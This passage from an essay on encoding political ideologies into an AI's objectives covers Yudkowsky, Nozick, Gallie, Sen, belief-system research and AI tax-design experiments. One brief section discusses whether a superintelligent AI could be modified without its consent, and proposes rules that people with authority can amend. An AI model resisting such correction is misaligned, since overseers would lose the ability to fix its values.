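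The third example, happiness, makes this ban wider than the argument about means and ends supports. Many people want happiness for itself and would still want it whatever they learned about its results. Yudkowsky therefore needs another reason to keep it out of the machine. One is that the programmers may be wrong about what is good, as well as about how to achieve it. An AI can correct its predictions without correcting its utility function, so a mistaken end would stay in place just as a mistaken system would. Another reason is fairness, since the programmers are few and the AI would affect everyone.

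He applied the ban to his own politics. He described himself as strongly individualistic, and his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He imagined a good superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish when nobody needed it any longer. But he thought the ban kept him from programming any of this into a friendly AI.

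Hanson did not think this kept Yudkowsky from imposing his values. In his reply, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he said that a man can love Suzy, a type of woman, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects, but "even very meta loves are loves". Similarly, an AI that carries out whatever a certain process derives from everyone's wishes still carries out its designer's preference for that process. Many people would see an attempt to put such an AI in charge of the world as an act of war against them.

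Yudkowsky answered that someone who voluntarily cuts a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie, even though both act on something they value. He said that by Hanson's reasoning, George Washington was just a tyrant who wanted democracy. A commenter on the post replied that Washington had personally crushed a rebellion of farmers against the new government's taxes.

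Each of them is partly right. Giving everyone's wishes some weight differs from giving weight only to one's own, and the people affected have reason to care about the difference. But equal shares are not neutral, because one of the three people may have baked the pie and think it belongs to her. The philosopher Robert Nozick would have taken her side, at least if she had acquired the ingredients justly. His politics are the hardest case for the argument about means and ends.

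### Values that people hold as ends

In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that the only legitimate state is one that protects life, liberty, property and contract and does nothing more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he did not defend rights by appealing to their good results. He thought there are things nobody may do to a person, even if doing them would be best for society as a whole. A patient may reasonably accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. But society is not a large person who can make that trade. If officials take something from one person to help others, they use him for the others' benefit, and he gets nothing in return.

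A libertarian who thinks this way could accept good evidence that a new tax would leave nearly everyone better off and still oppose the tax. His position does not depend on a prediction that low taxes will make people rich. Writing it into a machine therefore does not lock in the kind of prediction that appears in the first step of Yudkowsky's argument.

Other people defend much the same policies for their results. According to the encyclopedia, Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, the economists whose work is often credited with converting Nozick to libertarianism, were "not at all friends of natural rights theory". John Stuart Mill, according to the notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021), thought there was a utilitarian case for economic liberty, one based on its benefits, and kept it separate from his defence of free thought and expression. The same free market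 can therefore be a means for one supporter and an end for another, and a machine given only the word "libertarianism" can't tell which is meant.

Positions like Nozick's are not unusual. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia: The Aftershock*, an essay on the website libertarianism.org, describes how theories of justice and rights largely displaced utilitarianism in English-speaking political philosophy after the late 1960s. People who are not libertarians hold such commitments too. An egalitarian may object to a society of masters and servants even if the servants eat well. Residents of the valley may want to vote on their own water plan even though the AI's plan would save a few more orchards. Taking part in the decision is part of what they want, so proof that the AI rations water better than voters do would not by itself settle whether the AI should decide.

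Expected utility can accommodate such views. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, notes that the theory also works with values that are not utilitarian. In the earlier example, let *w* be the value the programmer places on having her favoured system, whether or not it delivers the results. This adds *w* to the system's score. If the system has a 0.2 chance of working, its score is now −20 + *w*, which is higher than the alternative's 20 when *w* is more than 40.

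| Worth of the system in itself (*w*) | Score at a 0.7 chance | Score at a 0.2 chance | Chance below which the alternative is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | −20 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 85 | 10 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 105 | 30 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 135 | 60 | None |

Someone whose *w* is above 70 would choose the system even if it were certain to fail in every other respect. For that person, a machine with the system built in would act the same as one that reconsiders it every morning, so nothing is lost by fixing the decision in advance. Yudkowsky's argument therefore defeats political programmes that people hold for their results, but not values that they hold for their own sake.

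An adherent who relies on this has to be honest about the size of *w*. She can test it by asking whether she would still want public ownership of industry if it left workers poorer and no freer. If not, her *w* is too small to outweigh those results, and good evidence of them should change her mind. Her *w* is zero only if she would not care who owned industry as long as the results were the same. She must also avoid double counting. If she likes markets because they leave people free, and freedom is already part of the 100 points for success, she can't add it again as *w*.

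People often find it difficult to tell which of their values are means and which are ends. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief, although the first is a means to something like the second. An opponent of the ban may value freedom for itself or for what it leads to, and may not know which. Hypothetical questions help, but the post warns that misleading dilemmas can produce wrong answers.

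### Rights as limits on the options

Nozick would have rejected *w* as an account of his view, however large the number. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people unless the sheriff executes a man he knows is innocent. If the sheriff gives every violated right the same large negative score, one violation is better than five, so he should execute the man. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* reports that Nozick called this kind of reasoning a "utilitarianism of rights" and gives his reason for rejecting it.

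For Nozick, rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. A programmer could represent them by having the program discard every option that violates a right and then choose the highest-scoring option left. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, the sheriff faces no dilemma on this view. He may not kill the innocent man. He may save the others by permissible means, but he has no duty to.

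Nozick's principle is a precise instruction only when no risk is involved. Driving an ambulance through a town carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian. If any chance of violating a right rules an option out, the machine can do almost nothing. The programmer therefore has to set a threshold, which the principle alone does not provide.

Philosophers also disagree about whether rights are absolute. According to the summary of *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Nozick slides illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". It may be wrong to treat people merely as resources for others, yet permissible to tax them in some emergencies. If rights are weighty but limited, a finite *w* is the better model, and bad enough results can outweigh them. With a *w* of 50, for example, the programmer should give up her system once its chance of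 working falls below 0.13.

Even Nozick's case for the minimal state depends partly on a prediction. The economist Murray Rothbard also started from individual rights, but he concluded that even a minimal state is illegitimate. Nozick replied that if people began without a state and paid private agencies to protect them, one agency would come to dominate each area and gradually turn into a minimal state without violating anyone's rights. Some of his reasons, such as market pressure and economies of scale, depend on how firms and customers behave. If an AI that held rights as ends found that he was wrong about the market for protection, it would have reason to doubt his defence of the minimal state while still respecting rights as firmly as before.

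The political philosopher John Rawls held that social and economic inequalities should be arranged to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. A person can hold that principle as an end, but economists have to work out which tax rate satisfies it.

### The case for rules that do not bend

A designer who cares only about results may still want some rules to stay fixed, partly because fixed rules make an AI more predictable. Yudkowsky accepted that a programmer who launches a search for the best answer gives up the ability to say in advance what it will be. That does no harm in chess, but a farmer deciding whether to plant an orchard needs to know that his right to water will outlast the AI's next forecast. If the AI reassigns the water whenever it calculates that someone else should have it, he may never plant the trees, and everyone loses the fruit. Even a chess program relies on fixed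 rules, since it searches only among legal moves, however much an illegal one would help.

Another reason is that the AI's predictions may be wrong, or someone may have tampered with them. If an AI will suspend an election whenever it expects good to come of it, a politician who wants to stay in office only has to convince it that voting this year is dangerous. The AI might also come up with such an argument on its own. The Stanford encyclopedia describes Nozick's rights as bulwarks against conduct that promotes even the most radiant "or apparently radiant" social end. The word "apparently" matters because people who are about to do something terrible for the general good usually think they have good reasons.

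Some invented numbers show how strong this case can be. Suppose that suspending an election gains 20 when the AI is right to do it and loses 1,000 when it is wrong, because a government that has escaped one election may never hold another. Unless the AI is right more than fifty times for each time it is wrong, people do better if it never suspends elections. The AI may be certain in every case, including those where it is wrong, so its confidence is not a reason to make an exception.

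Yudkowsky's framework allows for this reasoning. The rule is itself a means, and it rests on a prediction about how often the AI will misjudge, which can also be wrong. If the AI becomes reliable enough, the fixed rule begins to do more harm than good, and the harm will continue if the AI cannot drop the rule. A rule that tells the AI not to act also has drawbacks. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked what he would do with unlimited power to avoid taking over the world, and argued that doing nothing is also a choice, which leaves sick people as sick as before. A follower of Nozick would answer that failing to help someone is not the same as wronging him. People who judge by results cannot give that answer and have to count the losses from inaction.

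The case for fixed rules is also much stronger for some rules than for others. To justify "never suspend an election", we need only predict that exceptions will rarely be worth the risk, while "run the economy by central planning" or "never regulate a market" requires predictions about thousands of goods in conditions nobody has yet seen. The AI's fallibility can justify a few narrow prohibitions, but it gives little support to building a whole economic system into the AI, because the people who chose the system are fallible too.

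Much then depends on who can change the rule. A judge may have to apply a constitution she thinks is mistaken, but voters can still amend it. A designer could likewise build an AI that never sets a rule aside because of its own predictions but accepts amendments from people with the authority to make them. The AI would then resist clever arguments for abandoning the rule, and people could still correct the rule if it turned out badly.

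Yudkowsky wrote that programmers can rewrite an AI while they are more capable than it is, but that surely nobody could modify a superhumanly intelligent AI without its consent. If he is right, the AI must be willing to accept amendments before it reaches that point, or whatever rules it has by then will be permanent.

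## How much an ideology decides

Yudkowsky's argument about means and ends counts against building a political programme into an AI, but it does not rule out values that people hold for their own sake. A designer could leave out policies like rent control and free trade and give the AI only an ideology's values, such as liberty, equality or social justice. But people who share a value often want incompatible things done in its name, so the values alone may not determine how the AI should behave. Many of these disagreements begin with what the word means.

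### Words that stay in dispute

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) argued that people who disagree about whether a painting is in oils or tempera still agree on what "painted in oils" means, whereas people who disagree about whether it is a work of art also disagree about what should count as art. He called a concept essentially contested if using it properly always involves disputes about its proper use, and he gave art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" as examples.

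He explained the idea with an imaginary sport similar to skittles. It has no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Every team's bowling has some speed, direction, swerve and spin, but supporters disagree about which of these matters most. Each group can give good reasons for calling its own team the champions, and there is no general rule for deciding between them.

Gallie set out five defining conditions:

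1. The word praises some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

He needed two more conditions to distinguish these concepts from confusions. All sides must accept the authority of the same original example, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain what that example achieved. Otherwise the word may cover two different concepts, and people could stop arguing once they had told them apart.

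Gallie thinks democracy meets the five defining conditions. Some people think democracy is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Others give priority to every citizen's equal chance of reaching office, and still others to continuous participation in political life. In the drought, an AI that followed the first view would obey the elected council. An AI that followed the second might open the water board to farmhands and villagers, and one that followed the third might put each week's ration to a public meeting.

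Gallie found two common ideas of social justice. In one, people receive what they have earned. In the other, people work together and share the product so that everyone who takes part can live a worthwhile life. He called the first liberal and the second socialist, but thought that any genuine morality contained both. Suppose a farmer who spent his savings on efficient irrigation has earned the water he saves, but a household with a sick child needs it. An AI instructed to "promote social justice" would still have to decide which of them should get the water.

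A designer can stipulate a meaning, for instance that democracy means majority elections. This makes the specification more precise, but it commits the AI to one side of the dispute. Collecting examples does not easily solve the problem either. Gallie remarked that one proper use of such a word does not reliably show how the same person will use it in a new situation, where the new use may be just as proper.

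An ideology does narrow the choice. *Political Philosophy and Ideology* (Freeden, 2018) describes an ideology as a cluster of concepts that get their meaning from one another. Adherents "decontest" a word by treating one of its disputed meanings as settled. Liberty paired with the development of individuality means something quite different from liberty paired with unlimited accumulation of property. An AI that linked liberty to property might let the farms sell their water to the highest bidder, while one that linked it to individuality might start by making sure that every household had enough water to live as it chose.

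"Liberty as liberals understand it" is a better instruction than "liberty", but it still covers a family of views. *Rooms with shifting views* (Times Higher Education, 1998), a review of an earlier book by Freeden, explains that he divides an ideology's concepts into core, adjacent and peripheral ones, and that different combinations produce different versions of the same ideology. Liberals, for example, have given markets and welfare different weights for well over a century, and this has produced different versions of liberalism. In *Ideology*, Freeden (2023) argued that ideologies are now "in pieces", as people pass on short messages and borrow ideas across the old boundaries between ideologies. A designer would therefore have to specify whose liberalism she meant and from what year.

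### A libertarian case for patents, and one against

Suppose the designer avoids the broad families of ideology and chooses a narrow version of libertarianism with two principles: people own themselves, including their labour, and they own whatever they make from materials that are rightfully theirs. An engineer in the valley has patented a pump that halves the water an orchard needs. A farmer asks the AI to draw up plans so that he can build one, but the engineer refuses permission. Should the AI help the farmer?

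The case for the patent starts from the inventor's labour. She owns her mind and its work, and she took the design from nobody, because it did not exist until she produced it. If people own what they make, she owns the design, and a farmer who copies it uses the product of her labour without her consent. The AI should therefore refuse. The novelist Ayn Rand defended patents in roughly this way, as protection for a person's right to the product of his mind.

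The case against the patent starts from the farmer's ownership of his steel, his tools and his hands. If he builds a pump, the engineer still has her own and still knows how to make more. The patent lets her forbid him to shape his own steel on his own land, so it gives her partial control over what he owns. If people own themselves and their materials, she has no right to that control, and the AI should draw the plans. Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian who practised patent law, rejects patents on similar grounds. He holds that property rules exist because two people cannot use the same physical thing at once, which is not true of an idea.

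Neither argument contains a logical error. They differ on whether a design is something a person can own, which the two principles leave open. A more exact definition of "labour" or "steel" would not settle the question, so the designer has to add a third principle, which some sincere libertarians will reject.

She could also compromise. Nozick thought a patent could be legitimate because others would not have the invention without the inventor. But he thought that anyone who invented the same thing independently should be free to use it, and that patents should expire. The AI would then have to answer further questions, such as whether the farmer had thought of the pump himself.

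Libertarianism does settle some questions. Libertarians on both sides of the patent dispute would stop the AI from stealing the engineer's pump or forcing the farmer to work for her. Knowing that a designer is a libertarian therefore rules out many AI designs, but not enough to identify a single one.

### When two commitments conflict

Adding principles to an ideology can settle questions it left open, but it can also produce a set of principles that no action satisfies. In his 1970 paper "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal", the economist Amartya Sen proved that this can happen with two commitments many liberals share. The first, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better for society. The second is a very small amount of personal liberty, which requires that at least two people each have some private matter in which their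 own preference settles which outcome is better.

Sen's example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Mr A, a prude, would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Mr B read it. Mr B would enjoy the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of Mr A having to read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
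|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | Nobody reads it | A reads it | B reads it |
| Mr B | A reads it | B reads it | Nobody reads it |

Compare the outcomes in pairs:

- Whether A reads the book or nobody does is A's own business. He would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" is better than "A reads it".
- Whether B reads the book or nobody does is B's own business. He would like to, so "B reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
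- Both men prefer "A reads it" to "B reads it", so the first commitment makes it better.

The three judgments form a cycle. Whichever outcome an AI chose, another would be better according to one of its two commitments. A utility function can't represent these judgments, because it would have to score "A reads it" above "B reads it", "B reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "A reads it", which would make the score for "A reads it" higher than itself.

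Sen's theorem is that no method of choosing can honour both commitments for every possible set of preferences. The two don't always conflict. If each man cared only about his own reading, A would not read the book, B would, and nobody would have grounds for complaint. The conflict comes from preferences about other people's private lives. Those are common in politics, where many voters have strong opinions about what their neighbours should read, smoke or do in bed.

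Nozick avoided the problem by treating rights as limits on the options. A decides what A reads, B decides what B reads, and any social ranking applies only to the options that remain. B ends up with the book, even though both men would have preferred A to have it. They might then sign a contract in which A promises to read it and B promises not to. But A would be tempted to skip pages and B to borrow another copy, and enforcing the contract would require watching what both men read, which is hard to reconcile with personal liberty.

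Nozick's solution is consistent and gives liberty priority over unanimity. Another liberal might put unanimity first, particularly if the private matter were trivial and the shared benefit large. A designer has to rank the two commitments before the AI meets such a case, and choosing liberalism does not settle the ranking.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The disputes so far concern things that adherents have had time to argue about. A powerful AI might also create situations that no political writer planned for. For example, it might find a way to copy a person, memories included. If Anna were copied, two women would remember buying her house.

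Self-ownership suggests that each woman owns herself. It is harder to say who owns the house, since both remember working for it but only one body did the work. The clinic made the second Anna from its own materials, so by the rule that people own what they make, it owns her. Libertarians would surely reject that result, just as followers of John Locke had to deny that parents own their children when critics pointed out that parents make them. They would have to amend the rule, and could do so in more than one way.

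Other ideologies do no better. Democrats believe in one person, one vote, but a man who makes 10,000 copies of himself before an election would have 10,001 votes. If the copies share a single vote, each has almost no say in the laws he must obey. Socialists who allot water by need would give every copy a full ration, so the man who copied himself most would control the largest share. They could ration copying instead, but then they would be deciding who may create a person, a power many socialists would not want any authority to have.

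Ideologies do absorb new events. Freeden places such events at an ideology's periphery, where adherents interpret them through its core values, which may change a little in turn. After terrorist attacks in Europe, for example, adherents of some ideologies wanted closed borders and counterattacks. Others condemned the attacks just as strongly but also wanted to address their social causes and help refugees. Adherents arrived at these responses by arguing, and nobody could have derived all of them from the founding texts.

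The law has similar cases. Freeden notes that the highest courts of West Germany and the United States took opposing positions on abortion in the 1970s, both by principled argument. The German court emphasised the dignity of unborn life, with the Nazi past in mind, while the American court relied on a woman's right to privacy. He adds that a state can't avoid the question by saying nothing, because it would then be endorsing whatever practice already exists. An AI running a clinic would be in a similar position. While it waited for adherents of its ideology to agree about copying, it would be either making copies or refusing to.

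### Guessing the rest from what adherents believe

When an ideology's principles don't settle a question, a designer might have the AI predict what adherents would say. If adherents' opinions correlate strongly enough, the AI should be able to infer the rest from a few known ones. Political scientists have measured these correlations.

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Among politicians, at least, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension, probably also opposes nationalising industry and steeply progressive taxes. Converse examined 1956 interviews with a national sample of American adults and sorted people by how they explained their opinions of the parties and candidates.

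| How people judged parties and candidates | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| Relied on an abstract scale, nearly always liberal to conservative | 2.5% |
| Mentioned such a scale but relied on it little, or seemed unsure of it | 9% |
| By benefits to groups, such as workers or farmers | 42% |
| By good or bad times, or one narrow policy | 24% |
| Without reference to policy | 22.5% |

When interviewers returned in 1960, about 37 per cent could not say what "liberal" and "conservative" meant. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working men against the rich, but he also felt strongly that government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Kalmoe (2020) lists four signs that a citizen may hold an ideology: identifying with a label, taking consistent positions, keeping them over time, and having beliefs that predict other things. This man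 identified with a label but showed little of the other three, so an AI that predicted his opinions from the label would have got them wrong.

These figures are old, and *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (Wattenberg 2019) found that many more Americans now have well-developed belief systems than in 2000, when researchers had last applied Converse's categories. A designer might prefer to copy an ideology's best-informed adherents anyway, but Converse's explanation of why their opinions fit together doesn't help her much. He thought the links were more social than psychological, and more psychological than logical. A few creative people put together a set of beliefs, and others adopt it as a package, often without learning why the beliefs go together. The Shakers, an American religious sect, combined plain dress, celibacy and shared property with enthusiasm for labour-saving machines,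 which surprises visitors who expect them to resemble the Amish.

More recent work on well-informed people supports the same conclusion. Coppock and Green (2022) report that when elites change one opinion, their related opinions don't change with it. Yet their opinions are consistent with each other at any given time. One possible reason, suggested by an experiment, is that others may be more likely to scold them for inconsistency.

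Hyrum and Verlan Lewis, a historian and a political scientist, take the social explanation furthest in *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023). They argue that no underlying principle connects, say, opposing abortion with wanting lower taxes. People join a side first, because of family, friends or one issue they care about, and then adopt the side's other positions. If its leaders change their minds, most followers do too, as many American conservatives did on free trade under Donald Trump. If the Lewises are right, an AI can't derive a conservative position on a new question, because none exists until conservatives take one.

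Other researchers think the package has psychological roots. The psychologist John Jost and three colleagues argued in 2003 that conservatism joins resistance to change with acceptance of inequality, and that both appeal to people who want to reduce uncertainty and threat. They pooled 88 samples from 12 countries, with 22,818 cases. Conservatism had an average correlation of 0.34 with dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity, and of −0.32 with openness to new experience. These correlations are modest, since each trait accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's politics.

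Enke (2020) offers different evidence for coherence. People's views on separate policies correlate in very similar ways across the Western world, which would be unlikely if each country's parties had combined their policies at random. He attributes part of the pattern to moral universalism, the extent to which people are as altruistic and trusting towards strangers as towards those close to them. This helps explain why the left and the right each support some kinds of government spending and oppose others.

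The pattern weakens outside the West. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) used 229 national survey samples from ninety-nine nations and found that cultural and economic conservatism were more often negatively correlated than positively correlated. In many places, people who want the state to uphold traditional morals also want it to protect jobs and incomes. An AI that had learned the American pattern would tend to guess these people's economic opinions wrongly.

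This fits a study by Malka's team of more than 70,000 people in 51 countries, which Bownds describes in *Personality and Ideology* (2015). People with conservative personalities tended to have conservative attitudes to abortion, homosexuality and immigration, but Malka and Soto (2015) argue that economic attitudes are different because several influences on them can conflict. For example, someone who craves security may like a generous state pension until her party tells her that conservatives oppose it. Even the psychology of social conservatism varies between countries. Yilmaz and Alper, in *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism*, analysed data on 7,263 people from 30 societies and found that intuitive thinking was more strongly linked to social conservatism in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

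Jost and Enke give good reason to think that ideologies are more than random bundles of opinions, at least in the West. An AI could therefore guess an adherent's opinion on a familiar subject better than chance, but it could not deduce what the ideology requires. Being able to guess people's opinions on pensions would also be little help with Anna's house.

### Ten commandments and 245 motives

If the principles don't generate the missing answers and the adherents' opinions don't reliably predict them, the designer has only what she wrote down. In 2004, Yudkowsky attacked the idea of programming an AI with a list of moral principles. People kept offering him four great principles, or ten commandments, and he complained that none of these people had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong.

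He put his objection in terms of a utility function. Suppose that everything people care about has 245 components, U1 to U245, which add up to a total score. The number is only an illustration, and he granted that human minds don't run on utility functions. A designer's ten commandments give the machine rough copies of the first ten components, V1 to V10. The copies may be slightly off, but the greater danger is that the machine lacks U11 to U245.

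A machine that maximises its score will give up any amount of a component missing from its list for the smallest gain in a listed one. Suppose that one plan for the valley scores 100 on the ten listed components and 500 on the other 235, while a second plan scores 101 and 0. People would choose the first plan for its total of 600, but the machine would choose the second because its score counts only the listed components. Yudkowsky's own example was an AI that kept people from harm at the expense of their liberty.

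An ideology is especially likely to leave out things people value, because its founders were usually writing about governments. A liberal pamphlet on taxation needn't mention friendship, jokes or the pleasure of making one's own mistakes, since its author expected people to look after those themselves. Such omissions did little harm when the reader was a finance minister, but they matter much more if the reader is an AI that could rearrange a whole society to improve the quantities the pamphlet discusses.

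A libertarian may reasonably answer that her list is short on purpose, because it covers only what the AI must not do and leaves U11 to U245 to the people who care about them. An AI that only respects prohibitions has no score to raise by sacrificing them. But the town wants its AI to do something about the reservoir. Once the AI has a goal, the prohibitions protect only what they mention, and a plan can make life in the valley much worse without touching anybody's body or property.

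Yudkowsky's second complaint was that short principles work only on human readers. People imagine giving their commandments to an attentive student, who would fill in the rest from shared feelings and common sense, and they assume a machine would do the same. In 2004 no machine could do this. Today's language models have learned from court judgments, novels and complaints about landlords. If someone tells such a model to keep the residents safe, it can work out that they would not want to be locked indoors. The ten words no longer have to contain all 245 motives, because the model has already learned the background needed to interpret them.

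This is a strong reply to the objection that a machine will give a principle an absurdly literal reading. But it doesn't show that the machine will act on what it understands, since a con man can understand what his victim wants and still cheat him. Developers still have to train a model to follow the sensible reading of an instruction, including in situations its training examples didn't cover. Experiments have begun to measure how far a model extends an outlook from a few examples to new questions.

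Understanding an ideology also can't create agreement that its followers have never reached. A model trained on both Rand and Kinsella can explain the libertarian dispute over patents better than most libertarians can. If someone asks it for the libertarian view, it should report that there are two. But the farmer has asked for drawings of the pump, and the AI must either make them or refuse.

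## Turning an economic programme into an objective

If libertarian principles don't settle whether the AI should draw the pump, its designer might turn to economics. Economists already work with numbers such as output, income and prices, and a machine can maximise a number. The designer still has to choose which number, even for a goal like "make the valley richer", which seems to leave less to argue about than "promote social justice".

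### Four formulas

A social welfare function turns the welfare of many people into one ranking of outcomes. Suppose the AI must choose between three long-term plans for the valley, and the plans affect only three people. The table gives each person's welfare under each plan, where 0 means destitution.

| Plan | Orchard owner | Shopkeeper | Farmhand | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
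| X | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Y | 30 | 12 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 1,080 |
| Z | 18 | 12 | 9 | 39 | 9 | 1,944 |

A designer who adds up welfare chooses Y, one who looks only at the worst-off person chooses X, and one who multiplies welfare chooses Z. All three agree on the facts in the table and calculate correctly, but they disagree ethically about which formula to use.

Many economic programmes avoid measuring welfare and aim instead at output or total surplus. Output is the market value of what people produce. If the figures in the table were thousands of pounds of income, maximising output would also lead to Y. Output is fairly easy to measure because sales leave records, but it omits whatever nobody sells, so a paid childminder adds to it and a grandmother who minds her grandchildren does not. Total surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for goods minus what the goods cost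 to make, so it depends on what people can afford as well as what they need. If the orchard owner bids £300 for a tankful of water and the farmhand can bid only £30, the surplus is larger when the water goes to the orchard, even if the farmhand is thirsty.

A utilitarian would maximise the sum of welfare. This sum counts a thirsty person's need whether or not she can pay, but it requires a common unit for different people's welfare, and nobody can measure welfare in such a unit. If the farmhand's scores should have been five times as large (50, 15 and 45), the sums become 70, 57 and 75, and Z becomes the best plan. Even with perfect measurement, the sum ignores how welfare is distributed. On the original scale, moving from Z to Y counts as an improvement because the orchard owner gains 12 while the farmhand loses 6.

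Economists often replace the missing meter with an assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. A standard formula sets this rate with one parameter, η (eta). If the table's figures are incomes again, the plan with the highest total welfare under this formula depends on η, and a designer could defend any of the following three values as utilitarian. With η at 0, a pound is worth the same to everyone, so Y is best. With η at 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and adding logarithms ranks the plans as multiplying the incomes does, so Z is best. With η at 11, the farmhand's income matters so much that X is best.

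Maximising the lowest score is one way to apply Rawls's concern for the least advantaged. The designer must be able to tell who is worst off, but doesn't need to know how much better off anyone else is. Only the lowest score counts, so an AI with this objective would reject a plan that raised the orchard owner and the shopkeeper to 1,000 each if the farmhand's score fell from 10 to 9.

Economists call the product of welfares Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who used a product in his theory of bargaining. Doubling the farmhand's welfare counts for as much as doubling the orchard owner's. The product needs no common unit, since measuring the farmhand's welfare in units one-fifth the size multiplies all three products by five without changing their order. But the order does depend on where zero is. If the designer had set zero 20 points lower, raising everyone's score by 20,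 the products would be 27,000 for X, 36,800 for Y and 35,264 for Z, and she would choose Y. The formula also fails for scores below zero, because two negative scores multiply to a positive number.

All of these formulas measure only outcomes. They leave out how the orchard owner acquired his orchard, which would matter to Nozick, and who approved the plan, which would matter to a democrat. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) also conclude from work by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen that nobody can build a coherent social welfare function solely from people's assessments of their own welfare. Someone must add a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with it.

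### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues at Salesforce and Harvard gave a formula of this kind to a learning system and let it set taxes in a simulated economy. Four workers moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The workers differed in skill, earning between 11.3 and 22.2 coins per house. Each was a neural network that learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever had raised its score. The score rose with the worker's coins, at a diminishing rate, and fell with its labour.

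Another network, the planner, acted as the government. It set a rate for every income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and at the end of the year the simulation divided the revenue equally among the workers. The researchers trained the planner to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, where productivity was the sum of everyone's coins and equality was measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

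The workers and the planner disrupt each other's learning, because a new tax changes which work pays, and the workers' response changes which tax is best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the researchers dealt with this by letting the workers adapt to random taxes before the planner began to learn.

The simulated workers behaved in some recognisable ways. Without taxes, the less skilled ones learned to gather materials and sell them to the best builder. With taxes, high earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. The planner's taxes still scored 16 per cent better than a leading tax formula devised by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When people recruited online played the game for money, the learned tax did only about as well as Saez's on the trade-off between equality and productivity, though it did better on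 a measure that gave more weight to the poor.

Multiplying equality by productivity is a less even-handed compromise than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues defined equality using the Gini index of inequality, and with that definition the product for four people is a weighted sum of their coins. The poorest person's coins have a weight of 2, the next person's 4/3, the next 2/3, and the richest person's 0. A coin that the richest worker keeps therefore adds nothing to the planner's score, and that worker can raise the score only through taxes and trade. Some people would endorse these weights, but few would guess them from the name. In the valley, the same measure gives X and Z 30 each and Y 18.

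In a second paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained planners on two objectives, the same product and an average of the workers' utilities that gave lower earners more weight. They called the average "utilitarian", although in 2020 they had used that word for a sum that weighted everyone equally. With four workers, the learned taxes beat Saez's by 12 per cent on the product and 8 per cent on the weighted average. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

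Both objectives led to similar tax rates in the smaller economy. With ten workers the schedules diverged, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximised the product. Saez's tax always scored higher than a simplified version of the US federal income tax on the weighted average, but the federal tax often scored higher on the product. So a politician who asked which of these two taxes was better could get either answer, depending on a formula she might never see.

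Zheng and colleagues had no intuitive explanation for the planner's rates, and they warned against applying their conclusions to any real economy. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers who had worked on this and similar experiments, noted that the original planner had set rates above 50 per cent at every income and as high as 80 per cent for low earners, which few governments would consider. Low earners got a share of the revenue back, but an 80 per cent rate still left them little reason to earn more. A later version modelled the trade-off between deaths and unemployment in the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the review, this line of research is still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

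### A rule that players voted for

In the other experiment, the people affected decided which outcome was better. For *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind, put online players in groups of four. Every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or pay them into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

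The study compared three rules, each named after a political philosophy. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and pays in 5, while the three poor players have 2 coins each and pay in all of them. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. The table shows what each rule pays out, and how often players who had tried both that rule and one designed by the AI preferred the AI's.

| Rule | Basis of payment | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Vote for the AI's rule |
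|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Number of coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

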